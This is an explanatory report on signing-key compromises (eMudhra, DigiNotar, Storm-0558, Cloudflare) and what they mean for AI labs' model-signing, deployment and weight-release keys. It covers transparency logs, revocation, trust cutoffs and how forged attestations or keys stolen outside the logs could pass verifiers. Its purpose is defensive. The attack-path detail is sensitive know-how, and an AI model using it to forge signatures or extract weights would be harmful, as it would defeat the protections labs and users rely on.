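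Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root behind the website intermediates from its list of trusted roots. Firefox did not need this, but Jackson explained in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that the removal protected other software that copies Mozilla's list but cannot block a single intermediate. Jackson also warned that some servers would become unreachable for that software until they moved to new certificates. Blocking the eight weak intermediates alone disrupted almost nothing, because they had never issued a certificate to a customer, but removing a root also cuts off the sound certificates beneath it. Mozilla Bugzilla's main entry on the case, *eMudhra* (2026), links to two complaints that Indian government websites would not load, including the site where small businesses register.

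Not every copy will get a fix, and Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that old releases, forgotten containers and embedded devices would be the hardest to reach (*Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, 2026). The weak intermediate certificates do not expire until April 2040, and a device that never checks for revocation could accept forged certificates until then.

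### Eight authorities that eMudhra had called unaffected

The other eight keys from the April 2025 ceremony used RSA, a different type of cryptography. On October 19, two days after the researcher's report, eMudhra wrote that these had taken a different path through the script "and are therefore not impacted". It withdrew that claim in November because the RSA keys had gone through the same step. The script had not shortened them, and they remained strong, but their secret parts had been in the ceremony computer's memory. The computer's logs and files could not reliably show what had happened to them there. eMudhra concluded that it "cannot positively demonstrate" that it had followed its own rule on moving keys into and out of an HSM, and it revoked all eight authorities.

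This revocation affected customers because four of the authorities had been in use since May, and eMudhra listed 195 certificates that they had issued, 29 of them for its own domains. If eMudhra had examined the ceremony computer before answering in October, it could have started moving these customers about three weeks sooner.

eMudhra's choice of reason code then started a dispute. An authority can attach a code to a revocation to explain it. For the first eight, eMudhra had used the code for a compromised authority. For the RSA authorities it used `cessationOfOperation`, which means that the certificate is no longer needed and that nobody suspects its key. Participants on Bugzilla asked why it had not chosen `keyCompromise`. In eMudhra's favor, the keys are strong and nobody has shown that anyone copied them. But the company revoked them precisely because it could not rule that out, and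 a code that denies any suspicion does not fit that reason. A verifier that checks for revocation will normally reject the certificate under either code. The difference shows in how people treat older signatures, because someone who reads that an authority merely closed has no reason to re-examine programs signed under it.

Chrome's root program was not satisfied either. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Chrome Root Program (2026) wrote that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys. Chrome would stop trusting website certificates from eMudhra's remaining root that were first logged after November 16, 2026, but would still accept earlier ones. The date comes from the transparency log, not the authority, so backdating a certificate would not get around the cutoff.

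eMudhra's chairman blamed social media for scrutiny "out of proportion" to a business that brought in 1% of revenue, and named compliance costs and free competitors as further reasons for leaving it. Investors reacted more strongly than the 1% would suggest, and the company's shares fell 40% in two days.

### What carries over to an AI lab

DigiNotar and eMudhra both acted quickly on the keys and certificates they knew about and were wrong about the rest. A lab that has just found malware on a build machine may not yet know which keys are safe. It would do better to tell customers that a key is safe only if it can show the key was out of reach, and to describe the others as under investigation. To show that, it needs records of where each key has been, stored somewhere other than the build machine.

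Outsiders supplied the decisive information in all three cases. Sectigo's email to eMudhra shows that a published address for security reports is of little use if a spam filter blocks the reports. A lab can also repeat eMudhra's mistake when it creates a model-signing key, and users' checks would not reveal it because they would pass with a weak key too. It can guard against this by comparing the public key it is about to publish with the one its HSM reports.

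Even if a lab guards its own keys well, a failure like DigiCert's can expose it on systems such as Windows, which accept code-signing certificates from many authorities. The lab is responsible for noticing a false certificate in its name and getting the authority to revoke it.

An AI lab whose model-signing key leaked could not protect users as quickly as the browsers did. Google could protect Chrome users in under two hours because it controls the verifier on their devices and can send it new instructions. Apple can do something similar for a lab's Mac apps. But most people who verify a signed model run the tool themselves with a certificate they downloaded earlier, and no vendor can tell that tool to reject a key. The lab could publish a new certificate and a warning, but it would depend on users reading the warning. The Go team was in a similar position, since it could ship a fix but could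 not install it for users. If the lab had signed with a bare key pair, it would have no certificate to revoke. A lab could match Google's speed only for a deployment key, because it runs those verifiers itself.

Labs also lack the outside pressure certificate authorities face. eMudhra revised its account of the RSA keys after discussions with the browsers' root programs, which could question it in public and remove its roots if the answers were unsatisfactory. Nobody has that power over a lab's model-signing key, so a lab that wrongly declared a key unaffected might never have to correct itself.

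## How much can one stolen key do?

The intruders at DigiNotar could impersonate any website. A thief with OpenAI's Mac key could have signed programs only under OpenAI's name, and macOS would by default have blocked any that Apple had not notarized. A lab that has just lost a key needs to know which case it is closer to, because that decides whether it must revoke the key within hours or can give users a month to update. It can work out most of the blast radius by asking four questions:

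- Which verifiers accept the key?
- What kinds of object will they accept from it?
- How long will they go on accepting it?
- Does a thief also have to get past a second check that does not depend on the key?

How much a stolen key can do depends on how verifiers behave, which may differ from what the key's owner intended. A second check also has to be independent of the first to limit the damage. The workflow that exposed OpenAI's Mac signing key in March 2026 also had access to its notarization material. A thief who copied both could have submitted malware to Apple as OpenAI, with only Apple's own examination of the app left to stop it.

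### Files that already carry the signature

The lab also has to review what it has already signed. It needs the earliest date someone else could have had the key, because a thief could have made any signature that appeared after that date. For OpenAI's first exposure, the date was March 31, when the infected library ran, so the period in doubt was short. If nobody knows when a key leaked, the period in doubt goes back to the day its owner created it.

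A lab can confirm that its own files are genuine if it recorded their hashes when it signed them and the thief could not have edited the record. Outsiders usually have only the signature. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US government's standards institute, says they may still rely on it in some cases, such as when someone has physically protected the signature since before the compromise or when the signed data includes a reliable timestamp. The timestamp has to come from a party the thief does not control, since a thief can write any date into a file. The draft also limits this reliance to "highly controlled conditions" and to people who understand the risk.

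### Following a compromise down the chain

A stolen key can lead to further stolen keys. Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli worked out how to trace this automatically in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025). They extended MulVal, a program that takes a list of facts about a network and a set of rules about what attackers can do, and derives everything an attacker could reach and by what steps. The new rules include three about keys:

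1. If an attacker controls a machine that holds a signing key, the key is compromised.
2. If a compromised key signed a certificate, the certificate is compromised.
3. If verifiers check a piece of software against a compromised certificate, the software is malicious.

Any machine that runs malicious software is compromised, as are the build environments on it and the programs they produce. If one of those machines holds another signing key, the attacker can use that key to compromise more machines.

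The 2023 attack on 3CX, which makes business phone software, followed this pattern. Attackers compromised another company's download server and put a backdoor into a trading program called X_Trader. A 3CX employee installed it on a personal computer, and the attackers used the employee's connection to get into 3CX's network. They then inserted malicious code into the Windows and Mac apps that 3CX signed and sent to its customers. Soeiro and colleagues reproduced this path with their extended program. It needed both the older network rules and the new supply-chain rules to find the path, because each set covers different steps.

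The calculation is fast enough to use during an incident. On one computer with 32 GB of memory, it took 53 seconds for an invented network of 3,000 machines and 39,000 pieces of software, and 4 hours and 46 minutes for one with 15,000 machines and 195,000 pieces. Collecting the data it needs would take longer. The lab has to know what software ran on each machine, what went into each build and where it kept every key, and it will struggle to assemble that list after the intrusion has started.

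The result is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The published rules contain no dates, so they mark a program as malicious even if its owner signed it years before the theft. They also have no equivalent of notarization. But they can miss damage, because the first rule applies only to a key present on the compromised machine. At DigiNotar, the keys were in hardware security modules and the intruders sent commands to them. To cover such cases, an analyst would need to treat a key as present on every machine that can request its signatures. Soeiro and colleagues accept that every item on a path may be a false alarm, but argue that investigators would still have only a fraction of the network to examine.

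### Seven keys compared

The table applies the four questions to the keys an AI lab depends on. Its last column separates what has happened from what is only inferred from how the systems work.

| Key | Which verifiers accept it | What a thief could do with it | For how long | Second check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App signing, on Macs | Every Mac | Sign any program under the lab's name | Until Apple revokes the certificate or it expires | Notarization | Incidents at GitHub and OpenAI, with no known misuse |
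| Model signing | Users and servers that someone has set up to check | Sign any model files under the lab's name | Until each verifier drops the old public key | The download site's controls on who may publish | Reasoning |
| Deployment authorization | The lab's own build and serving systems | Approve any build or model | Until the lab removes the public key from every system | Access to those systems | Reasoning |
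| CA intermediate | Any program that trusts the root above it | Certify a public key under any name | Until the program's maker blocks it or it expires, in 2040 for eMudhra's | Transparency logs in some browsers, which expose a false certificate but do not stop it | Incidents at DigiNotar and eMudhra |
| One chip's attestation key | Any service that accepts that type of chip | Claim that an unprotected machine is protected | Until the maker or the service rejects the chip | A list of approved chips, or a report from another maker's chip | Researchers' attacks |
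| Chip maker's root key | Every service that relies on that maker's attestation | Invent chips and certify them as genuine | Until every service replaces the root | A report from another maker's chip | Reasoning |
| Key-release service | None, because it signs nothing | Obtain the keys that decrypt the weights | Permanently, for any weights the thief decrypts | Access to the encrypted files | Reasoning from published designs |

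A chip's attestation key belongs to a single processor, but a thief can use it to forge reports from any computer, and a service that accepts any genuine chip of that type will accept them. The forged reports can deceive users as well as the key service. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement in which a user also checks the machine before sending private data, so a thief could collect that data along with the key to the weights.

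A lab can limit the damage by keeping a list of the chips it uses. The list does not help if the thief has the maker's root key, because the thief could then certify a new key under the identity of a listed chip.

The takeover of a key-release service may be the worst loss in the table for a lab whose weights are secret. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the authority that releases keys also controls the reference values, which are the measurements that count as approved, and the audit of past releases. An intruder with that authority's full powers could therefore take the key to the weights and tamper with the record of the theft. A lab could reduce the risk of tampering by copying every release record to a system that the service's administrators cannot change.

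### Storm-0558 and the key that opened the wrong mailboxes

In 2023 hackers used one Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyberattacks.

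Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts such as Outlook.com. A token states that a user has already logged in, so a mail server that accepts one does not ask for a password. Anyone who could forge tokens could therefore open a mailbox without knowing any of its owner's secrets. Companies and governments used a separate system with separate keys, and the consumer key should not have worked there.

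The stolen consumer key worked on government email because of a missing check. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the error to 2018, when the company began publishing its consumer and enterprise public keys in one place. Its code library confirmed that a signature was valid but did not check whether the key was meant for that type of account. When the mail system adopted the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library checked both, so they did not add the missing check.

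The key should also have been out of use by then, since Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but the company stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no alert for keys that were too old.

With the key and the missing check, the hackers could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They got into 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believed that the hackers chose to limit the number of victims, weighing what they wanted against the risk of discovery. The Cyber Safety Review Board believed that they also prioritized valuable and time-sensitive information. Microsoft found no sign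 that they had gone beyond email, but the key could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft's login system, some because they accepted consumer accounts on purpose and others because they lacked the same check.

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion on June 15, 2023, because it had paid for a more detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alerts for unusual activity. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into individual devices. It established only around June 26 that they were signing their own tokens.

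Blocking the key in late June ended the hackers' access and helped the investigation. Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key, so any token signed with it had to be a forgery, and the company could search its records for those tokens. The hackers kept trying the blocked key for a while and also turned to phishing, which Microsoft took as evidence that the block had worked.

Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who copied the key when it was made and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 the company announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. The dump had supposedly moved to a less protected network, where the hackers had taken over an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence of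 a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024. It still thought the key had most likely leaked through operational errors.

This left it unclear how far back the compromise went, since the hackers could have had the key for weeks or years. Microsoft dated the first malicious activity to May 2023, but the board heard that it might have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys. Microsoft prudently replaced other signing keys too, but a company that does not know how it lost one key cannot be certain that its replacements are safe.

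When an AI lab uses the same code to check signatures for two purposes, a key meant for one could also work for the other. If its test and production systems share a verifier, for example, an approval signed with the weakly guarded test key might let a model into production. The lab can check for this by signing a harmless file with each key and submitting it to every system that should reject that key's signature.

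### When a model-signing key matters

A stolen model-signing key helps an attacker only by making verifiers accept models they would otherwise reject. Most people who download a model do not check its signature, so an attacker who can get a tampered model to them does not need a key.

It is hard to make verifiers reject unsigned files because few people sign their work. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 399,520 code changes that programmers had uploaded to GitHub themselves and found that 38,586 of them, just under 10%, were correctly signed. These are changes to code rather than AI models, but the difficulty is similar. Where most files are unsigned, a verifier that required signatures would reject most of them, so people set it to accept unsigned files.

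A stolen key is more dangerous when a server loads any model with a valid signature and refuses the rest, because nobody looks at the file before it runs. Kalu and Davis point out that automated systems make a significant share of software downloads, which increases the number of machines that one bad release can reach. They also expect AI coding agents to download more software without a person choosing it, and recommend that agents check signatures first. That would stop many fakes, but it would make a stolen key more useful to an attacker.

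The thief would still have to deliver the file, and the download site's controls on who may publish are a second check, though they have failed before. Kalu and Davis cite a 2013 break-in at RubyGems.org, the main download site for the Ruby programming language, after which its operators rebuilt the service and verified the packages on it. In 2016 the same site had a flaw that could have let someone replace certain packages. A stolen model-signing key therefore makes a difference only to users who check signatures. They are still better off than people who check nothing, because an attacker needs both the key and a way to deliver the file to deceive them.

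Tampering can spread through quantized copies, which are models converted to run on ordinary computers. If a thief signed a tampered model and other people quantized it, their copies would contain the tampering but not the lab's signature, so revoking the key would not affect them. The 198 repositories of quantized models that Liu and Tsai examined came from 61 publishers, so a lab tracing copies would have to deal with many people it does not know. Repeating the conversion to check a copy would not help either, because an exact match would prove only that the copy came from the tampered file.

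### Why a lab cannot recall weights

Revoking a Mac app's certificate can stop the app from opening, because macOS checks the certificate. But model weights are data, and people can run them with software that doesn't check signatures. If a lab revokes the signature on an openly released model, some verifiers will reject the download, but existing copies will keep working. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that the company can neither add safeguards to these open models nor revoke access to them after release.

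The same is true of secret weights once a thief has decrypted them. If a forged attestation causes a key-release service to hand over the decryption key, the lab can reject the chip used in the forgery, re-encrypt its stored weights with a new key and destroy the old one. This protects the copies the thief has not reached, but the thief's own copy will work for as long as anyone wants to use that model, whereas a stolen signing key loses its value when the last verifier stops accepting it.

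A lab that suspects a forged attestation therefore has good reason to stop all key releases before it investigates. The disruption may be modest for a few hours, because servers that are already running have the decrypted weights in protected memory and can continue. New or restarted servers have to wait until releases resume.

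## How would a lab find out that a key had leaked?

A thief who copies a signing key can use it on a computer the lab has never seen, and the signed files do not reveal the theft. The lab has to compare its record of what it meant to sign with a record of what was actually signed. The record of actual signatures can come from the lab's own signing equipment, public logs, another company's records or outsiders who come across a suspicious file, but each of these sources misses some thefts.

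### The lab's own records

A lab that keeps its key in a hardware security module (HSM) can have the device log every signature and have its build system log which job requested it. The lab also needs a register of approved releases that lists the hash of each file or manifest approved for signing. A program can then check whether each hash in the HSM log appears in the register. If a hash is missing from the register, either someone used the key without permission or an employee skipped the paperwork.

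This comparison can detect an intruder who sends commands to the HSM. It cannot detect signatures made with a copied key, because those never pass through the device. It would also miss malicious code slipped into an approved build, as happened at SolarWinds.

An intruder may also delete log entries, and this possibility made DigiNotar's logs unreliable. The lab should therefore copy each entry immediately to a system that its signing staff cannot change. A key stored as an ordinary file has no signing log, so the lab can only look for signs that someone copied it, such as an unfamiliar login or a large download from a code repository.

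### How a transparency log works

To detect the use of a copied key, the lab needs a record that the thief cannot avoid creating. A transparency log provides one if verifiers reject anything not in it. The log's operator could try to change or delete entries, so the log is designed to let outsiders detect that.

The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. A program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash is left, the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator regularly signs a checkpoint, which contains the current root and the number of entries.

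An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose the log has eight entries and a verifier wants to check the third. The verifier hashes that entry and needs only three more hashes from the log: that of the fourth entry, the joint hash of the first two, and the joint hash of the last four. Combining the four hashes in order should give the root in the signed checkpoint. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles, so a proof for a log with a million entries has about 20 hashes.

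A consistency proof shows that nobody changed old entries as the log grew. If the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today, the operator supplies a single hash of the four new ones. Combining it with yesterday's root should give today's root. If someone had altered or removed one of the first four entries, the result would not match.

An operator could still keep two versions of the log, one for the victim that includes a forged entry and one for the lab that omits it. Each version would pass both checks. Independent parties called witnesses guard against this "split view". Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that a witness signs a checkpoint only after checking that it is consistent with those it signed before. A witness that has signed one version will therefore not sign the other. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets software require signatures from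 a minimum number of witnesses before it trusts an inclusion proof. An attacker would then have to corrupt enough witnesses as well as the log.

### What three public logs record

Certificate Transparency records website certificates, including the names they cover and the authority that issued them. Engineers developed it after the DigiNotar break-in. The internet standards body IETF (2021) wrote in version 2.0 of the protocol that clients should eventually refuse any certificate not in a log. Many browsers now require signed timestamps from at least two logs. Each timestamp commits its log to including the certificate. The cryptography engineer Valsorda notes that software using newer kinds of log checks an inclusion proof instead, and that these logs are better protected against split views.

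Sigstore, the signing service that Google recommends for models, runs a log called Rekor. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that an entry for a software package identifies the automated workflow that started the signing and the workflow's code repository. A second log records the short-lived certificates that Sigstore issues, according to Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*.

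Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's log of the measurements (hashes) of all code that runs on them. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Someone who stole Apple's software-signing key and wanted to run altered server software would therefore have to publish its hash first.

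Apple also promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if relevant updates came out earlier. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing releases and checking the log's consistency, and a reward of up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover. The log cannot expose a server that reports false measurements, because a forged attestation report can contain hashes from a genuine release. The security company Trail of Bits cautioned in its 2024 review, *PCC*, that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", so users still depend on Apple to protect those keys.

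### Who watches the logs?

A log helps only if the owner of the name or key notices a malicious entry, because the log does not stop anyone from adding one. Trail of Bits warns that a log without monitoring loses much of its value. Cloudflare offers to email customers when a new website certificate appears for their domain. The service covers more than 650,000 domains, but Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* states that alerts are off by default.

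Cloudflare runs both transparency logs and this monitoring service, but it missed unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, its own internet address that millions of devices use to look up website names. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued the twelve certificates between February 2024 and August 2025, apparently for internal tests.

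Cloudflare's system failed to send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. The company also lacked good filters for the large number of certificates issued in its name, so it had not turned on alerts for all of its domains.

Someone pointed out Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare misjudged two reports sent through its official channel, and acted on September 3 after a message on a public mailing list. The first certificate was by then more than 18 months old. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack, and called the discovery lucky. Most software that looks up names through 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to be in a log, so it would have worked the same if Fina had not logged them.

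A publisher can monitor Rekor with a free program called rekor-monitor, which checks the log's consistency and reports new signatures made under the publisher's identity. In December 2025, Trail of Bits, which helped prepare the program for everyday use, still described a hosted service where people could sign up for alerts as a next step. An AI lab that signs models with Sigstore should therefore assume that nobody is checking the log on its behalf unless it has set up a monitor itself.

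### App signing has no comparable log

Nobody has to publish the certificates that companies use to sign apps. Members of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and software makers agree on rules, have discussed a public log of them since at least February 2024. One difficulty, according to the Forum's *Code Signing Certificate Working Group Draft Minutes Feb 28, 2024 F2F Meeting* (2024), is that signed code "can last forever", so the log would have to keep its entries for much longer than logs of website certificates do.

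According to CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025), criminals often get certificates from several authorities, and when one authority revokes a certificate, the others normally do not hear about it. Participants in the meeting thought a log would help investigators. Two weeks later, the group still treated logging as an idea and raised privacy concerns, according to its *2025-10-30 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025). In June 2026, Microsoft proposed a narrower framework for sharing information about abusive customers with participating authorities.

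With a public log of code-signing certificates, a company could spot a certificate that an authority had wrongly issued in its name, which would have helped in a case like DigiCert's. OpenAI could not have used such a log to find out whether someone was using its Mac key, because a thief with a stolen key uses the owner's existing certificate and no new one appears. To detect the use of a stolen key, a log would have to record every signature, as Rekor does for software signed through Sigstore.

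### Forty approvals and 41 signatures

Suppose a lab keeps its model-signing key in an HSM and submits every signature to a public log. Last quarter it approved 40 signatures, but the log holds 41 under its key. (The numbers are invented.) The lab takes these steps:

1. It lists the manifest hashes of the 40 approved models from its register.
2. It downloads the log entries made under its public key and checks the log's consistency.
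3. It matches the two lists by manifest hash.
4. It looks for any unmatched hash in the HSM's log.

Forty entries match. The remaining entry covers a manifest that nobody at the lab approved, and the lab can use the HSM's log to help work out where it came from.

| Approved | In the HSM's log | In the public log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 41 | Someone signed outside the HSM, so a copy of the key exists |
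| 40 | 41 | 41 | Someone used the HSM without approval |
| 40 | 41 | 40 | The HSM made a signature that nobody submitted to the public log |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | No discrepancy, though a thief could have made signatures without logging them |

The lab should compare the hashes as well as the totals. If it had canceled one approved release and a thief had signed one model, the register and the public log would both show 40 entries. The totals could also differ without a leak if a build job ran twice and logged the same approved manifest twice. The lab could recognize the 41st entry as harmless because its hash is in the register.

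The lab will not find the extra entry immediately. In *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026) built a system in which servers run a packaged program only if it comes with proof that its signature is in Rekor. Entries typically appeared in the log about 12 minutes after submission. Detection can then take as long as the interval between the monitor's checks, so hourly checks would add up to an hour, and half an hour on average.

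Fotiou and colleagues suggest that servers accept a program only after its entry has been in the log for a set time. A longer wait gives the lab more time to catch a forgery but also delays urgent security fixes. The wait should be longer than the interval between the monitor's checks, since someone also has to investigate the alert and block the file.

This approach suits deployment authorization, because the lab runs the verifiers and can make all of them require a log entry. A public log might reveal when the lab was preparing an unreleased model, so the lab could instead run a private log and have outside witnesses sign its checkpoints, which disclose only a root hash and the number of entries.

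The method fails if verifiers accept signatures that are not in the public log. A thief with a copy of the key would sign a 41st model and not submit it to that log. The register, the HSM's log and the public log would all show 40 models, and the forged model would still pass users' checks. A lab that signs models with a bare key pair or a company certificate has this problem unless it sets up a log and gets users to require an entry in it.

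### Records that other companies keep

OpenAI checked Apple's notarization records for misuse after both of its exposures in 2026. According to Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution*, a developer who finds an unauthorized program in those records can ask Apple to revoke the program's ticket, the approval Apple issues for notarized software.

These records leave out anything a thief never sent to Apple. Apple says anyone in the distribution chain can have a signed program notarized, so the developer's own submission history may also miss programs that a thief submitted through a different account. A lab should therefore ask Apple to search by signing certificate as well as checking its own account's history. OpenAI's wording suggests that its April review covered everything notarized with the exposed certificate.

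Other usage records can work similarly, as the State Department's log of mailbox access did in the Storm-0558 case. But no company has a complete record of signed Windows programs or signed models.

### Reports from outsiders

Security companies collect malicious files and look at who signed them. A file that carries the lab's signature but matches nothing in the lab's register is direct evidence that someone misused the key. Outsiders exposed the problems at DigiCert and eMudhra, and OpenAI asked unnamed partners to watch for misuse of its certificates.

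Participants in the October 2025 meeting regarded outright theft of code-signing certificates as relatively rare. Most large criminal campaigns need a steady supply of certificates, which their operators prefer to get through fake companies. Stolen certificates tend to be used by skilled, well-funded groups. Such a group might use an AI lab's key against only a few chosen people, and security researchers might never see the signed file, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a key is safe.

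Reports can also be misjudged or missed, like the two that Cloudflare misjudged and the email that ended up in eMudhra's quarantine. Certificate authorities have a shared database, CCADB, that lists where to report problems. AI labs need to publish their own contact address and have someone who understands signing read the reports. If a lab reports a false certificate to the authority that issued it, it should also ask what else the authority found. Authorities often discover and revoke related certificates after one report, but outsiders usually do not hear about them.

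### False alarms and decoys

Monitoring fails if people stop reading the alerts. Cloudflare used to email customers about every certificate it renewed for them. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Yang and Nakarikanti quote a customer who turned the alerts off everywhere and said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Routine renewals will become more frequent because the maximum lifetime of website certificates is due to fall to 47 days by 2029.

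Cloudflare fixed this by matching log entries against its own records. It first considered using a fingerprint of the certificate, but the ordering system could compute that only after receiving the final certificate, and by then an earlier version had already reached the log and set off an alert. The company now records a hash of the public key when it creates the key pair, before any version of the certificate reaches a log. If the key in a log entry matches a recorded hash, Cloudflare sends no alert.

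A lab can copy the timing by entering each manifest's hash in its register before signing. It should not use the same kind of identifier, because Cloudflare's filter works only if nobody else has the secret key. If a thief had a copy of the lab's key, a filter that ignored everything signed with that key would hide the forgeries. The lab has to check the hash of each signed manifest against the register instead.

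Decoys produce fewer false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, though an employee or a security scanner may still set one off by accident. A lab can put a fake password or access token beside a real signing key and set up an alert for any attempt to use the fake. Malware that collects every credential in a repository, as in the May 2026 attack, would probably take the decoy too, but the lab would get an alert only if the thief tried it. A decoy signing key works less well because the thief can sign with it offline without the lab noticing.

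### When the records do not settle it

Sometimes a lab cannot tell whether anyone copied a key. Computers often keep no record of a program reading a file, and malware can hide stolen data in ordinary encrypted traffic. OpenAI, for example, could not rule out theft after its first exposure. Logs may also be gone by the time someone needs them, as in the Storm-0558 investigation.

Another company's assurances also can't rule out a leak. Fina told Cloudflare that it had destroyed the secret keys for the twelve certificates, but Cloudflare could not verify this and kept looking for misuse.

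A thief can also keep a key for later use, so a lab that cannot settle the question should replace the key anyway.

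## Why can a revoked key still be trusted?

Replacing a leaked key doesn't by itself stop verifiers from accepting the old one. The notice of revocation may reach them late or not at all. Even after it arrives, some files signed with the old key can stay valid, depending on the revocation date.

### How a revocation reaches a verifier

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which a certificate authority (CA) lists the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. A verifier downloads the list from an address normally given in the certificate and keeps its copy for a while to save traffic, so it can miss a recent revocation. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) gives the usual interval between updates as a day to a month. The list can also be incomplete. GoDaddy, which sells certificates, disclosed that a server change in February 2025 had kept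 7,899 revocations out of its lists for more than 24 hours.

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the verifier instead asks the authority's server about a single certificate. The server replies "good", "revoked" or "unknown". If it doesn't reply, most browsers accept the certificate anyway, which is called soft-fail. Browser makers chose this so that an outage at one authority would not make thousands of websites unreachable. However, an attacker who impersonates a website with a stolen key needs some control over the victim's connection, and can often use that control to block the query too.

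*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that browsers often failed to check whether certificates had been revoked. The researchers collected about 5 million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the internet, and authorities had revoked more than 8% of them. They then ran 244 test configurations on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No mobile browser checked for revocation. When the status of a website's own certificate was unavailable, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted the certificate.

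Chrome already used a list of revoked certificates that Google sent to browsers in advance, so an attacker could not defeat it by blocking a query at the moment of connection. But in 2015 the list covered only 0.35% of revoked certificates, because the full lists were too large to send to everyone.

Browsers have since improved by adopting CRLite, which compresses revocation data enough to send it out regularly, so that a browser can check certificates without contacting the authority (*Atlas*, 2026). Online queries remain weak. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) still describes most browsers as proceeding with the connection when a query fails, and some authorities are ending their query services. Google's authority set an end date of May 1, 2026, after customers asked for more time to remove their dependence on the service, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025). Software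 that fails softly and keeps querying an authority that no longer answers will accept every certificate from that authority.

Much software outside the browsers does not receive the pushed lists, but its makers can build a block into the program, as the Go team did for eMudhra's keys. Such a block works without a network connection. It suits a few dangerous CA keys better than the signing keys of individual companies, because the makers of a general-purpose verifier are unlikely to release a new version each time a publisher's key is compromised.

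### What an offline model loader sees

Some companies run models on servers with no internet connection. Suppose a lab revokes a stolen model-signing certificate, and an administrator then unknowingly copies a model signed by the thief onto such a server. The loading program checks the hashes, signature and certificates, and all of them pass. The certificate may give an address for revocation information, but the server cannot reach it.

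A loader that fails softly will load a model signed with a stolen key when it cannot check whether the key has been revoked. Refusing to load models in that situation would block the thief's model, but it would also block every legitimate one, even if no key had been stolen. An operator who needs the models to run will therefore probably allow the soft failure.

With a bare key pair, the server trusts a public-key file on its own disk until someone deletes it. The operator can reduce the risk by bringing in a fresh revocation list, or an updated key file, with each new model. The loader could then refuse to run if its list is more than, say, a week old. This limits how long a stolen key stays useful, but models will stop loading if somebody forgets the update.

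### Timestamps and the trust cutoff

A stolen website key loses most of its value when the certificate expires. Software is different because people install programs years after their release, and publishers do not want to re-sign everything whenever a certificate expires. They therefore add a trusted timestamp. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras) describes how the publisher sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. A verifier can then confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired and the computer is offline.

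A timestamp can also keep the signature on malware valid after the signing certificate expires. Authorities that issue code-signing certificates therefore have to keep publishing revocations after the certificates expire, whereas authorities that issue website certificates can drop expired certificates from their revocation lists.

When an authority revokes a code-signing certificate, it also sets an effective date, which serves as the trust cutoff. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, set out the rule that Windows follows. If *t_i* is the date of issue, *t_e* the expiry date, *t_r* the cutoff and *t_s* the time stamped on a file, the file remains valid after the revocation if

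*t_i* ≤ *t_s* < *t_r*

A hard revocation sets the revocation date to the certificate's issue date, which invalidates everything the key ever signed. A soft revocation sets it somewhere between the issue and expiry dates, so files signed before the revocation date remain valid.

Suppose that an authority issues a certificate on January 1, and the lab signs releases on March 1, May 1 and August 1. A thief copies the key on June 1 and signs malware on June 15 and September 1. The lab discovers the theft on September 10. (The dates are invented.)

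| Cutoff | Lab's releases that stay valid | Thief's files that stay valid |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | None | None |
| June 1 | March, May | None |
| July 1 | March, May | June 15 |
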